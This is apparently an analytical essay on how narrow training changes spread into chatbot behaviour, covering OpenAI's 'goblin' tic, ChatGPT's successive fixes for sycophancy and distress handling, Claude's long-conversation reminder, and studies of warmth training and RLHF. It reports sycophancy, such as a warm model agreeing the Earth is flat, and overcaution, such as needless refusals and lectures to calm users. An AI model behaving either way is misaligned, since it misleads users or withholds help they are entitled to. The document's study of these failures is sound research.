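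To check, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to examine answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. They compared how each reward signal had scored answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward stood out, scoring the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

That percentage is a share of datasets, and OpenAI did not publish how much higher the scores were. The comparison also does not prove that the word raised the scores, since an answer that mentions a goblin may be more playful throughout. Either way, reinforcement learning makes everything in a high-scoring answer somewhat more likely, including words that were there by chance.

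### How the goblins left the Nerdy personality

The habit grew at nearly the same relative rate outside the Nerdy setting as within it. To use invented numbers, mentions might have doubled from 4% to 8% of Nerdy answers and from 0.05% to 0.1% of other answers. The second increase is much smaller in percentage points, but ChatGPT gives 39 times as many other answers as Nerdy ones.

The habit can spread like this because all the personalities use the same model. The reward changes weights that also help produce ordinary answers, and the model does not necessarily learn to mention goblins only when a user has asked it to be nerdy. Another reward could teach it that distinction, but OpenAI apparently had none that penalized mentioning them at other times.

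OpenAI also described a feedback loop that could strengthen the habit. Reinforcement learning rewards a playful answer that happens to mention a goblin, so the model mentions goblins more often, including in the practice answers it writes during training. OpenAI then uses some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model still more likely to mention goblins, including in its next practice answers.

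The reuse matters because a Nerdy answer could go into the fine-tuning data without the Nerdy prompt. Nothing would then mark the goblin as part of a character, and the model would learn it as a normal way to write. OpenAI did not say whether it kept the prompts with the answers. It found many examples containing goblins and gremlins when it searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

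GPT-5.5 provides the best evidence that the habit no longer depended on the personality. OpenAI never offered the model with the Nerdy setting, yet it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 had. The loop's contribution is less clear, because the reward could also have spread the habit directly. Training a version without the reused answers would have separated the two effects, but OpenAI did not report doing so.

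An experiment inspired by the goblins suggests that the order of training matters. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on answers that all mentioned goblins, varying only the system prompt. They measured how often each model mentioned goblins with the prompt used in its training and with different ones.

| Prompt used in goblin training | Mentions with that prompt | Mentions with other prompts |
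|---|---|---|
| A specific persona | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| "You are a helpful assistant" | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| No system prompt first, then a specific persona | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The result for a specific persona seems to conflict with OpenAI's experience, especially since one of the personas in the study was the opening sentence of the real Nerdy prompt. Even with that sentence, the goblins largely stayed within the persona. But the habit spread widely if the model had already learned it without any system prompt. That earlier training had produced goblins in 46.4% of answers with other prompts, and training on just one persona then raised this to 68.0%.

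OpenAI trains its models in many stages, so something similar may have happened there. Once a few mentions of goblins had entered the general training data, further Nerdy training could have made them more common everywhere. This is speculative, because Zhao and colleagues used far smaller models than ChatGPT's and trained the goblins in by imitation, while OpenAI's reward worked through reinforcement learning.

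### The remedies

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's answers, as expected, because that personality accounted for two-thirds of the goblin mentions. Retiring it could not remove the remaining third, or correct a new model that had learned to use creature words generally.

For future models, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. Removing the reward is the most convincing of the remedies because it addresses the source of the habit. The filter is also needed because models would otherwise still learn the habit from old answers. But a filter catches only the words someone thought to include, and it can also remove good examples, such as those with legitimate mentions of frogs. OpenAI's post-mortem does not include results from a model trained with both remedies.

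GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so it got a quicker fix. Staff noticed the goblins as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and added an instruction to its prompt. The instruction bans mention of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and all other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Willison (2026) posted the text the day before OpenAI published its explanation. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the instruction was in a document OpenAI had put on GitHub with Codex's code.

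An instruction like this suppresses a habit without removing it from the model. This is fairly clear from the command OpenAI published that lets Codex users turn the goblins back on. Suppression can also be incomplete. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to accept harmful requests, then gave it a system prompt telling it to refuse them. The model still accepted 26.2% of the requests, down from 100% without the prompt.

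Like Claude Code's length limit, the goblin instruction is a line in a coding assistant's prompt that restrains a habit the model acquired in training. It seems less risky, because a coding assistant rarely needs to mention goblins or raccoons but may well need more than 25 words to explain what it is doing. But OpenAI did not publish an ablation, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the line affects anything else.

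Preventing the spread during training might work better than cleaning up afterward. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty whenever training changed how the model answered without a system prompt. When they trained on goblins under the "helpful assistant" prompt, the penalty reduced the share of answers with goblins under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%. Under the training prompt, goblins appeared in 61.0% of answers. A company could use the method without knowing which habit will spread. It would still have to decide which behavior to preserve, and the penalty wouldn't help if goblins were already common in the default answers.

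*The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI noticed this case only because the habit was a single noun that anyone could search for. Rewards may also change how often a model uses its tools or how it frames an ambiguous question, and no word search would reveal that. The essay concludes that such spread is probably much more common than the known cases suggest. It gives no count, and one would be hard to get, but it is right that these changes are hard to detect. A word search would not have revealed the damage from Claude Code's length limit either.

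## Repeated corrections to how ChatGPT and Claude handle distress

Since rolling back the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI has tried to correct ChatGPT for being too cold, too flattering and too quick to assume that someone is upset. These problems are much harder to measure than mentions of goblins, which OpenAI could find by searching for a word.

| Date | Change | OpenAI's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
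| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5, trained to flatter less | GPT-4o had been sycophantic |
| August 15, 2025 | A warmer GPT-5 | Users found GPT-5 too formal |
| October 3, 2025 | New responses to users in distress | Earlier responses often fell short |
| November 12, 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant, warmer by default | Users wanted a model that was enjoyable to talk to |
| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant, with more training on distress | Continued work on sensitive conversations |
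| March 3, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant, with fewer caveats and refusals | Users found GPT-5.2 Instant preachy and overcautious |

OpenAI gave these reasons itself, so it is fairly certain that each complaint led to the next change. The idea that the changes caused the complaints that followed them is mostly an inference by outsiders. OpenAI agreed that GPT-5 had felt too formal and that GPT-5.2 had sounded preachy, but did not blame either problem on an earlier correction.

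### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1

OpenAI listed "minimizing sycophancy" among the main advances in GPT-5. It had graded sample answers for sycophancy and used the grades as a reward signal in training, which it presented as a follow-up to the April rollback. According to the launch announcement, sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them fell from 14.5% to less than 6%.

Many users disliked GPT-5's manner and asked for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed from ChatGPT's menu. The company soon restored it for paying subscribers. On August 15 it also made GPT-5 friendlier, with small touches such as "Good question", and said it had found no increase in sycophancy in internal tests.

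The training against flattery probably helped make GPT-5 seem cold, but GPT-5 was a new model that also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. On launch day, a fault in the software that chose between its faster and slower versions made it seem less capable. Some people were also attached to GPT-4o's personality, so almost any replacement would have disappointed them.

The October update dealt more with people in crisis than with tone. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognize distress and guide users toward support from other people. OpenAI said this work followed from a commitment it made when it launched GPT-5. The company was also under pressure from a lawsuit that Adam Raine's parents had filed against it in August.

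On OpenAI's test of conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3% for the August 15 version of GPT-5 to 92.6% for the October 3 version. On its test for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, the share rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. The August version was apparently the one OpenAI had just made warmer, since the dates match. But the comparison does not include the launch-day version, so it cannot show whether the extra warmth had made these answers worse.

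GPT-5.1 Instant is a better case for studying warmth because OpenAI tested it against the October version. (ChatGPT's "Instant" models answer quickly, usually without long reasoning, and handle most everyday conversations.) OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the new model was more conversational but did slightly worse than the October version on mental health and emotional reliance. It still did better on both than the August version.

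OpenAI also measured bad responses among real users during A/B tests. Responses again seemed slightly worse on emotional reliance, but slightly better on mental health, though OpenAI had low statistical confidence in both results. The evidence that a warmer model encouraged more attachment is therefore weak.

### "Stop. Take a breath."

GPT-5.2 Instant came out a month later. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* describes the model's safety measures as largely unchanged, but the launch announcement mentions further targeted work on suicide, mental distress and emotional reliance. Users soon complained that the model lectured them and tried to calm them down when they were not upset.

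OpenAI accepted much of this criticism when it announced the next model. Its announcement, *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026), acknowledges that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely, that its tone could feel "cringe", and that it made unwarranted assumptions about users' intentions or emotions. OpenAI promised fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath."

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help calculating the path of an arrow over a very long distance. GPT-5.2 Instant first explained at length what it would not calculate, in case the user wanted to hit a real target, and offered to help with a story or simulation instead. GPT-5.3 Instant agreed at once and asked about the bow and the arrow's weight.

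In another example, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant's reply opened with "you're not broken, and it's not just you", which OpenAI called unnecessary and unhelpful. GPT-5.3 Instant instead began by saying that many people there struggle with dating, but it still gave unrequested reassurance, in a milder form. It said that this was not usually because something was wrong with them, and near the end it told the user that the problem was "Not a personal failure".

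The most likely explanation for GPT-5.2's manner is that OpenAI trained it to look for distress and it did so too readily. A model that learns phrases for slowing down a person in crisis may also use them with someone who is merely annoyed. The October update alone is a less likely cause, because GPT-5.1 came between that update and GPT-5.2, and the complaints concentrated on GPT-5.2. But OpenAI has not published an experiment testing whether the phrases disappear without the distress training.

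The correction in GPT-5.3 did more than reduce caveats, and its effects on medical advice were mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports an overall score of 54.1% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, down from 55.4% for GPT-5.2 Instant. The new model was better at asking for missing information and at expressing uncertainty that nobody could resolve. It was 10.1 percentage points worse on a group of criteria for handling emergencies, especially for judging when to ask more questions before sending someone to a doctor.

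### Scores across successive models

OpenAI publishes a system card, a document of test results, with most new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) compares four Instant models on the same tests. A score of 0.900 means 90% of the graded answers did not violate OpenAI's policies. In the simulated tests, another model plays a difficult user in a long conversation, and every reply is graded.

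| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.5 | Change from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.836 | 0.936 | 0.884 | 0.878 | Not significant |
| Sexual content | 0.932 | 0.940 | 0.857 | 0.806 | Significant fall |
| Mental health, simulated | 0.818 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | Comparable, according to OpenAI |
| Emotional reliance, simulated | 0.976 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.963 | Not significant |
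| Self-harm, simulated | 0.842 | 0.976 | 0.924 | 0.913 | Comparable, according to OpenAI |

OpenAI marked statistical significance only for the change from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.5. It used McNemar's test, which compares two models on the same conversations and counts only those where one passed and the other failed. Gore was the only other category of disallowed content where the score fell significantly. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3 in March, it reported regressions from GPT-5.2 on self-harm and sexual content. It said that the declines in two other categories had low statistical significance, which implies that the evidence for the self-harm and sexual content regressions was stronger, but it did not give the test results.

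GPT-5.2, the model that annoyed people by telling them to breathe, had the best self-harm scores of the four models. The next model was less cautious and did worse, with the share of bad answers on the ordinary self-harm test rising from 6.4% to 11.6%. One would expect this if OpenAI was trading off safety in a crisis against tolerable behavior the rest of the time.

GPT-5.3, however, kept GPT-5.2's perfect score on the mental health test, and its score for emotional reliance was slightly higher. Perhaps OpenAI removed the irritating phrases, such as those telling people to breathe, without affecting how the model responded to delusions. The fall in the score for sexual content also needs another explanation, since removing those phrases would not obviously make a model more willing to write erotica. A general reduction in refusals could have affected the scores for both sexual content and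 self-harm.

OpenAI's August 2026 card, *GPT-5.6*, extends the comparison to two updates to GPT-5.5 Instant and the two models that replaced it. Plus and Pro subscribers got GPT-5.6 Sol, while GPT-5.6 Luna apparently became the default on the free and cheapest paid plans.

| Test | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5, May update | GPT-5.5, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | Change from June update to Sol |
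|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.934 | 0.932 | Not significant |
| Sexual content | 0.888 | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.914 | 0.974 | Significant fall |
| Mental health, simulated | 0.984 | 0.996 | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.977 | Comparable, according to OpenAI |
| Emotional reliance, simulated | 0.987 | 0.965 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 | Comparable, according to OpenAI |
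| Self-harm, simulated | 0.816 | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 | Significant fall |

The June update suggests that a company can make a chatbot more pleasant without making it worse in a crisis, at least when it works on both at once. *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the update as a change to conversational quality that also made the model better at understanding what users wanted. The update raised both self-harm scores substantially.

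GPT-5.6 Sol then lost some of the gain. Bad replies in the simulated self-harm conversations rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, still a better result than GPT-5.5's at launch. OpenAI tested the models at their lowest reasoning setting because most people use ChatGPT that way, so the result may not apply to subscribers who choose a higher setting.

OpenAI soon replaced these default models. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 and Intelligent UI in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in October the company moved paid plans to GPT-6 Sol and free users to GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) still has a section on simulated conversations but adds one on MentalHealthBench, a new kind of measurement the company had introduced two weeks earlier.

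### OpenAI's answer: no increase among real users

OpenAI has responded to the falling self-harm scores in much the same way each time. For GPT-5.3, it said it had reviewed safety during online experiments and had not seen an increase in undesirable responses about self-harm. It said the same for GPT-5.5, this time also covering mental health and emotional reliance. It gave the same answer for GPT-5.6 Sol, where the fall in scores was statistically significant. In all three system cards, OpenAI promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why its offline and online results differed.

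This is a reasonable answer, because the offline tests are deliberately extreme. A model could do worse in a long, hostile simulation without doing worse with real users. But OpenAI did not publish the online figures, and "did not observe an increase" can also mean that the test was too small to detect one. In the GPT-5.1 card, OpenAI acknowledged that its online measurements had wide error bars, because bad responses in sensitive conversations are extremely rare and the A/B tests are relatively small.

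An A/B test could easily miss a serious change in how a model handles distress. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each version of a model handles a million conversations and that one in a thousand concerns self-harm. That leaves 1,000 relevant conversations per version. If the old model responds badly in 2% of them and the new model in 3%, the bad responses rise from about 20 to about 30. The standard error of that difference is roughly √(20 + 30) ≈ 7, so the increase is only about 1.4 standard errors. Chance could well produce a difference that size, and the company would correctly report no significant increase. Across a billion conversations, the same change would mean 10,000 more bad responses.

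OpenAI may have used much larger samples than this. It could settle the question by publishing the number of conversations and the margin of error, which would not expose any user's messages.

Independent evidence supports OpenAI on the longer trend. In August 2026, the research organization Transluce published an evaluation of 77 model variants from several companies, using more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in a mental health crisis. Newer models responded much better when the crisis was obvious, but sometimes still struggled with less clear cases, such as role-play or creative writing about suicide. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymized information about how people use their chatbots, which made the simulations more realistic. The study is good evidence that models improved over two years, but a particular version could still have been a temporary step back from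 the one before it.

### Limits of the score series

OpenAI built its tests from conversations that earlier models had handled badly. Such tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but they can distort comparisons between models. If two models are equally good but fail in different conversations, a test made from the first model's failures will make the second look better. The October 2025 gains on the mental health tests may be somewhat inflated for this reason, though the choice of conversations seems unlikely to explain a rise from 27.3% to 92.6%.

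Some offline tests also begin partway through a conversation that has already gone wrong. According to OpenAI, these are typically long exchanges in which the earlier turns contain an older model's undesirable answers. Testing whether the new model can recover from those answers is reasonable, but the results are weak evidence of how often it would get into such a conversation itself.

The tests also change. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.911 on simulated self-harm conversations in its own card, 0.924 in the May card and 0.816 in the August card. It was slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 on this test in May and slightly behind in August. OpenAI warned against comparing scores across cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. The model may have changed too. OpenAI said its first results for GPT-5.3 were for the version it shipped on February 26, 2026, whereas later cards used the latest version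 of each older model.

Even within one card, a few answers may noticeably change a score. OpenAI's tables don't give the number of conversations in each test, but in the May and August cards every score on the main extremism test (not the separate image test) matches a whole number out of 53. If that test had 53 conversations, one bad answer would lower the score by almost two percentage points. The self-harm test may be larger, but a difference such as 0.884 versus 0.878 still means very little.

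As with other comparisons of successive versions, the scores can't show which change was responsible. GPT-5.3 Instant refused less often, used web results in new ways, and had a different writing style, and OpenAI reported that it invented fewer facts. GPT-5.5 Instant was also the first Instant model that OpenAI considered capable enough in biology and cybersecurity to need additional safeguards.

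For the complaints about tone, the tests' most important limit is that they count an answer as a failure only if it violates a safety policy. Telling a calm person to stop and breathe doesn't violate such a policy, so a model could do this in every conversation and still score 1.000. GPT-5.2 Instant's perfect mental health score therefore did not show that users would find it overbearing. OpenAI acknowledged in March 2026 that problems of tone "don't always show up in benchmarks".

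MentalHealthBench may help with this. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) points out that most tests in this area focus on emergencies, and says the new one covers a wider range of conversations, including everyday stress and difficult relationships. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop it. A test that includes ordinary conversations could at least penalize a model for treating them as emergencies.

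Researchers had a similar argument about measurement in 2023, when many users believed that GPT-4 was getting worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same questions. In their first results, its accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse.

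Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the study had measured changed behavior, not lost ability. All the numbers in the first test were prime. When they added numbers that were not prime, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime", so neither was good at the task. The programs had failed mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code, and the study tested the code without removing them.

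Chen, Zaharia and Zou later tested a mixture of prime and other numbers, and accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. They attributed this partly to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked. Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the limits of the first results, but the study remains good evidence that a model can change a great deal under the same name. A developer whose software stops working will not care much whether the model's ability or its formatting changed.

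Their distinction also applies to ChatGPT's self-harm scores. GPT-5.3 Instant may have been as able as GPT-5.2 Instant to recognize someone in danger, but more likely to answer their question. If so, OpenAI could correct the problem by changing when the model becomes cautious. The scores rose within weeks, in the June 2026 update, which is consistent with that.

### Claude's reminder in long conversations

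Anthropic tried to address users' distress partly by inserting reminders into their chats with Claude. In 2025, users discovered that Claude received a "long conversation reminder" once a chat reached a certain length. It instructed Claude not to open with praise, to assess ideas critically, and to watch for signs of mania, psychosis or detachment from reality. If Claude noticed such signs, it was supposed to share its concerns openly and could suggest talking to a professional or a trusted person.

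Adding a reminder made sense because models tend to follow their original instructions less reliably as a chat gets longer, and many reported cases of chatbots reinforcing delusions involved very long conversations. A reminder repeats the instruction near the end of the text, where it is likely to have more influence.

Users complained that the reminder made Claude suspicious of people who were well. After hours of helping someone with a novel or a technical project, Claude could begin to question their state of mind. Because the reminder was attached to the user's message, Claude could also mistake it for something the user had written.

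The trigger was probably a large part of the problem. Length does not distinguish a delusional user from a novelist, and even a fairly accurate observer will raise many false alarms when looking for something rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose that the figure is much higher in long conversations with Claude, at 0.5%, and that Claude recognizes 80% of these cases but wrongly suspects 2% of everyone else. In 100,000 long conversations:

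- Claude correctly raises a concern with 400 of the 500 people who have symptoms.
- It wrongly raises one with 1,990 of the other 99,500.

About five out of six people who hear the concern would then be healthy. These error rates are invented, but they would be respectable for a brief judgment based only on text. Whether the result is acceptable depends on how Claude raises the concern, because a gentle question does a healthy person little harm but an accusation that they have lost touch with reality does a lot.

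Like the viral posts about Gemini, the complaints don't show how common the problem was. They also don't show exactly how much of the behavior came from the reminder rather than the model, because Anthropic had put similar language about mania and psychosis in Claude's main system prompt. Testing Claude on the same conversations with and without the reminder would isolate the reminder's effect, but Anthropic has not published such a comparison.

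Anthropic has described a possible trade-off between reducing sycophancy and avoiding excessive pushback. In a post about protecting users' well-being, it reported having newer models continue real conversations in which an older Claude model may have been sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Claude Opus 4.5 10%. Anthropic thought Haiku did better because its training had emphasized pushback, which sometimes felt excessive to users. It believed Opus scored lower because the company had reduced this tendency in that model.

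This is more direct than anything OpenAI has published about warmth, because Anthropic connects a particular training choice with both a user complaint and a score. It still isn't an experiment, since the models differ in size and many other ways. The percentages also look worse than they are, because Anthropic used a broad set of older conversations without selecting those that had gone wrong, so some may have had nothing to correct.

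Opus 4.5 did well on other tests. Anthropic found that in long conversations with a simulated user, all three models scored 70–85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions (lower is better). Anthropic also had the models continue real conversations about suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles, and Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. So reducing pushback did not make Opus generally worse with vulnerable users. It seems to have mattered mostly when a conversation was already sycophantic and the model needed to change its direction.

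Anthropic also tested for overcaution and found that Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless requests related to suicide and self-harm, such as questions about prevention research. That is an excellent result, but the test was narrow because it used single messages and counted only refusals. It would not detect a model that answers every question but asks after three hours whether the user is feeling all right. Anthropic ran these evaluations without Claude's system prompt to study the model itself, so the tests probably left out the reminder too.

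### Claude's advice to sleep

In 2026, users began complaining about a milder habit. Claude kept telling them to go to bed or stop working for the night. This can be sensible advice at two in the morning, but Claude often doesn't reliably know the user's local time. Even a kind suggestion also becomes tiresome when Claude repeats it in conversation after conversation.

Anthropic staff called Claude's habit of recommending rest a "character tic", but nobody has established its cause. Training Claude to care about users' well-being may have also taught it to recommend rest, which is an easy way to express concern. An instruction about well-being, in the system prompt or a reminder, may encourage the habit in long conversations. Claude may also have learned from human writing that long exchanges tend to end with somebody saying good night.

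Only the first two explanations would make the sleep advice a side effect of a behavior fix. As in the complaints about the long conversation reminder, Claude was showing concern for people who hadn't asked for it, but this resemblance is weak evidence of a common cause. The goblins are a reason for caution, because someone who saw only the answers would have been unlikely to guess that they came from a reward for nerdy explanations.

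Anthropic could test some of these possibilities easily. If the advice disappears when staff remove the reminders and the system prompt, those instructions are the cause. If it remains, staff would need to look at training and check whether any reward signal favors answers that recommend rest and whether such answers are common in the fine-tuning examples. OpenAI used the same two checks to trace the goblins.

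## Controlled experiments on narrow changes with wide effects

Anthropic could trace Claude's sleep advice by removing one suspected influence at a time. Outside researchers can't do this with Claude or ChatGPT, but they can make one change to a model they control and measure what else changes. Some have tested the mechanisms that companies or critics blamed for the public failures. Most of this work uses small models and simulated users, though Meta researchers ran one experiment on the company's chatbot.

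### Training for warmth

OpenAI said in August 2025 that making GPT-5 friendlier had not made it more sycophantic. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), published in *Nature*, reports experiments showing that warmth can make a model more sycophantic and less accurate in general.

The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 of the chatbot's responses. They had GPT-4o rewrite each response to be warmer, with more empathy and informal language, while preserving its meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models of different sizes on the rewritten responses. The warmth of the models' answers rose sharply over the first two passes through the data and then leveled off, so the researchers compared each original model with its version after two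 passes.

The warm models had higher error rates than the original models on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The researchers' main estimate of the average increase, which adjusts for differences between models and tests, is 7.43 points. The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the test, and the average relative increase was about 60%.

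The researchers also added statements to the questions, such as a remark about the user's mood or a wrong guess at the answer. In their example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm model offers sympathy and adds, "You're right, the Earth is flat!"

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
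|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.24 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These averages are all well below 30 points, but the abstract gives the increase as "+10 to +30 percentage points". The higher figures presumably come from particular combinations of model, test and added statement. The university's press release (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) describes the warm models as "up to 30% less accurate", which makes clear that 30 is a maximum. The average of 7.43 points is a better figure for a typical question.

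On standard benchmarks, the warm models did about as well as the originals in broad knowledge and school mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. A company that checked only these scores would have concluded that it had changed nothing but the model's style.

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the new data contain, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They made fewer mistakes than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions tested. This is good evidence that the warm style caused the damage. It is less clear which part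 of the style was responsible, because the cold answers were also more direct, and directness might protect accuracy. The warm answers were also shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the estimated effect of warmth from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

The results changed little between preprint and publication. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), had the same average of 7.43 points and the same range in its abstract. It tested cold training on only two models, and the published version added GPT-4o. The published title is also more careful, with "can reduce" in place of "makes".

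Telling a model in its system prompt to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. In the worst cases, when users stated false beliefs, accuracy fell by 14 points for one model and 12 for another. The reported instruction to match the user's vibe could therefore have contributed to GPT-4o's flattery, but the experiment suggests training would usually matter more.

The biggest difference from a commercial product is that the researchers trained the models only to imitate warm answers. OpenAI also rewards correct answers during training, which could offset the effect, and its tests of warmer models found little or no harm. The study applies more directly to small companies that build companion apps by fine-tuning an existing model. GPT-4o may also have softened some corrections when it rewrote them. If so, the models learned to agree partly from the examples themselves. The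 researchers compared 50 rewritten messages with the originals, which would reveal a common problem but could miss an occasional one.

### What human ratings reward

OpenAI partly blamed a reward based on users' ratings for the problems with the GPT-4o update. Researchers had suspected for years that ratings could teach a model to flatter. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of answers from a collection Anthropic had used in training. People had marked the more helpful answer in each pair. The researchers had GPT-4 label each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more friendly, and calculated how well each feature predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability that people would prefer an answer by more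 than about 6 percentage points, and people also preferred truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues then tested the preference model used to train Claude 2 on answers to users who had stated one of 266 misconceptions. The model rated a convincing, sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the model usually rated the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still rated the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

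Optimizing against such a preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to slant its feedback toward the user's opinion and to repeat the user's mistakes. In a separate test, the researchers generated up to 32 answers with an older Claude model and kept the one that the preference model scored highest, which made repeating the user's mistakes less common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so ratings were not its only source.

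Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, offer a mathematical explanation for such mixed results. In the idealized form of this training, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

(old probability) × e^(*βr*)

where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is how strongly training pursues reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and that agreeing answers score one point higher than corrections. If *β* is 1, agreement has a weight of 0.2 × 2.72 ≈ 0.54 and correction has a weight of 0.8, so the model now agrees 0.54 / 1.34 ≈ 40% of the time. If *β* is 2, it agrees about 65% of the time. If corrections score one point higher instead, training with *β* = 1 reduces agreement from 20% to about 8%.

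The same training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which kind of answer scores higher for a given prompt. Average scores can mislead when *β* is large, because a few flattering answers with extremely high scores can dominate. If a model almost never agrees with a particular false belief, training has little agreement to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favor agreeing with a user who is wrong. For each of a set of factual questions, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the rest, as the theory predicts.

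A Meta study from October 2026, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), weakens the claim that people simply like flattery. The researchers point out that agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophancy, so they also judged whether each user's claim was valid. In the preference data that Sharma and colleagues had used, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other answer in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims but only 3.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as a user's mistaken view of who was at fault in a quarrel.

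But the source of the ratings made a large difference. On Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, the gap for invalid moral claims was 23.4 points. In another collection, paid annotators in five countries slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims. Of the three collections, Chatbot Arena is the closest to ChatGPT's thumbs-up button, because the person who makes the mistaken claim also judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that ratings by the person who wrote the prompt would favor agreement more. The Arena result is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because the collections also differ in their topics, models and instructions.

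Companies also use AI judges to score answers, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether these judges can introduce sycophancy by accident. They had Claude write sets of grading instructions for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some sets rewarded it anyway. The set for social harmony told the judge to favor answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model with each set, and with an opposite set that played down the same quality.

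After 1,000 training steps, models rewarded for the 20 chosen qualities agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for models rewarded for the opposite qualities. The difference of 2.95 points was small but went in the same direction for all 20 qualities. However, the researchers had picked qualities likely to produce this difference, and with 20 picked at random, the direction varied. The experiment supports the mechanism behind ChatGPT's goblins, where a reward for one trait also favored another, but suggests that most such rewards won't consistently produce flattery.

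### Users' reactions and memory

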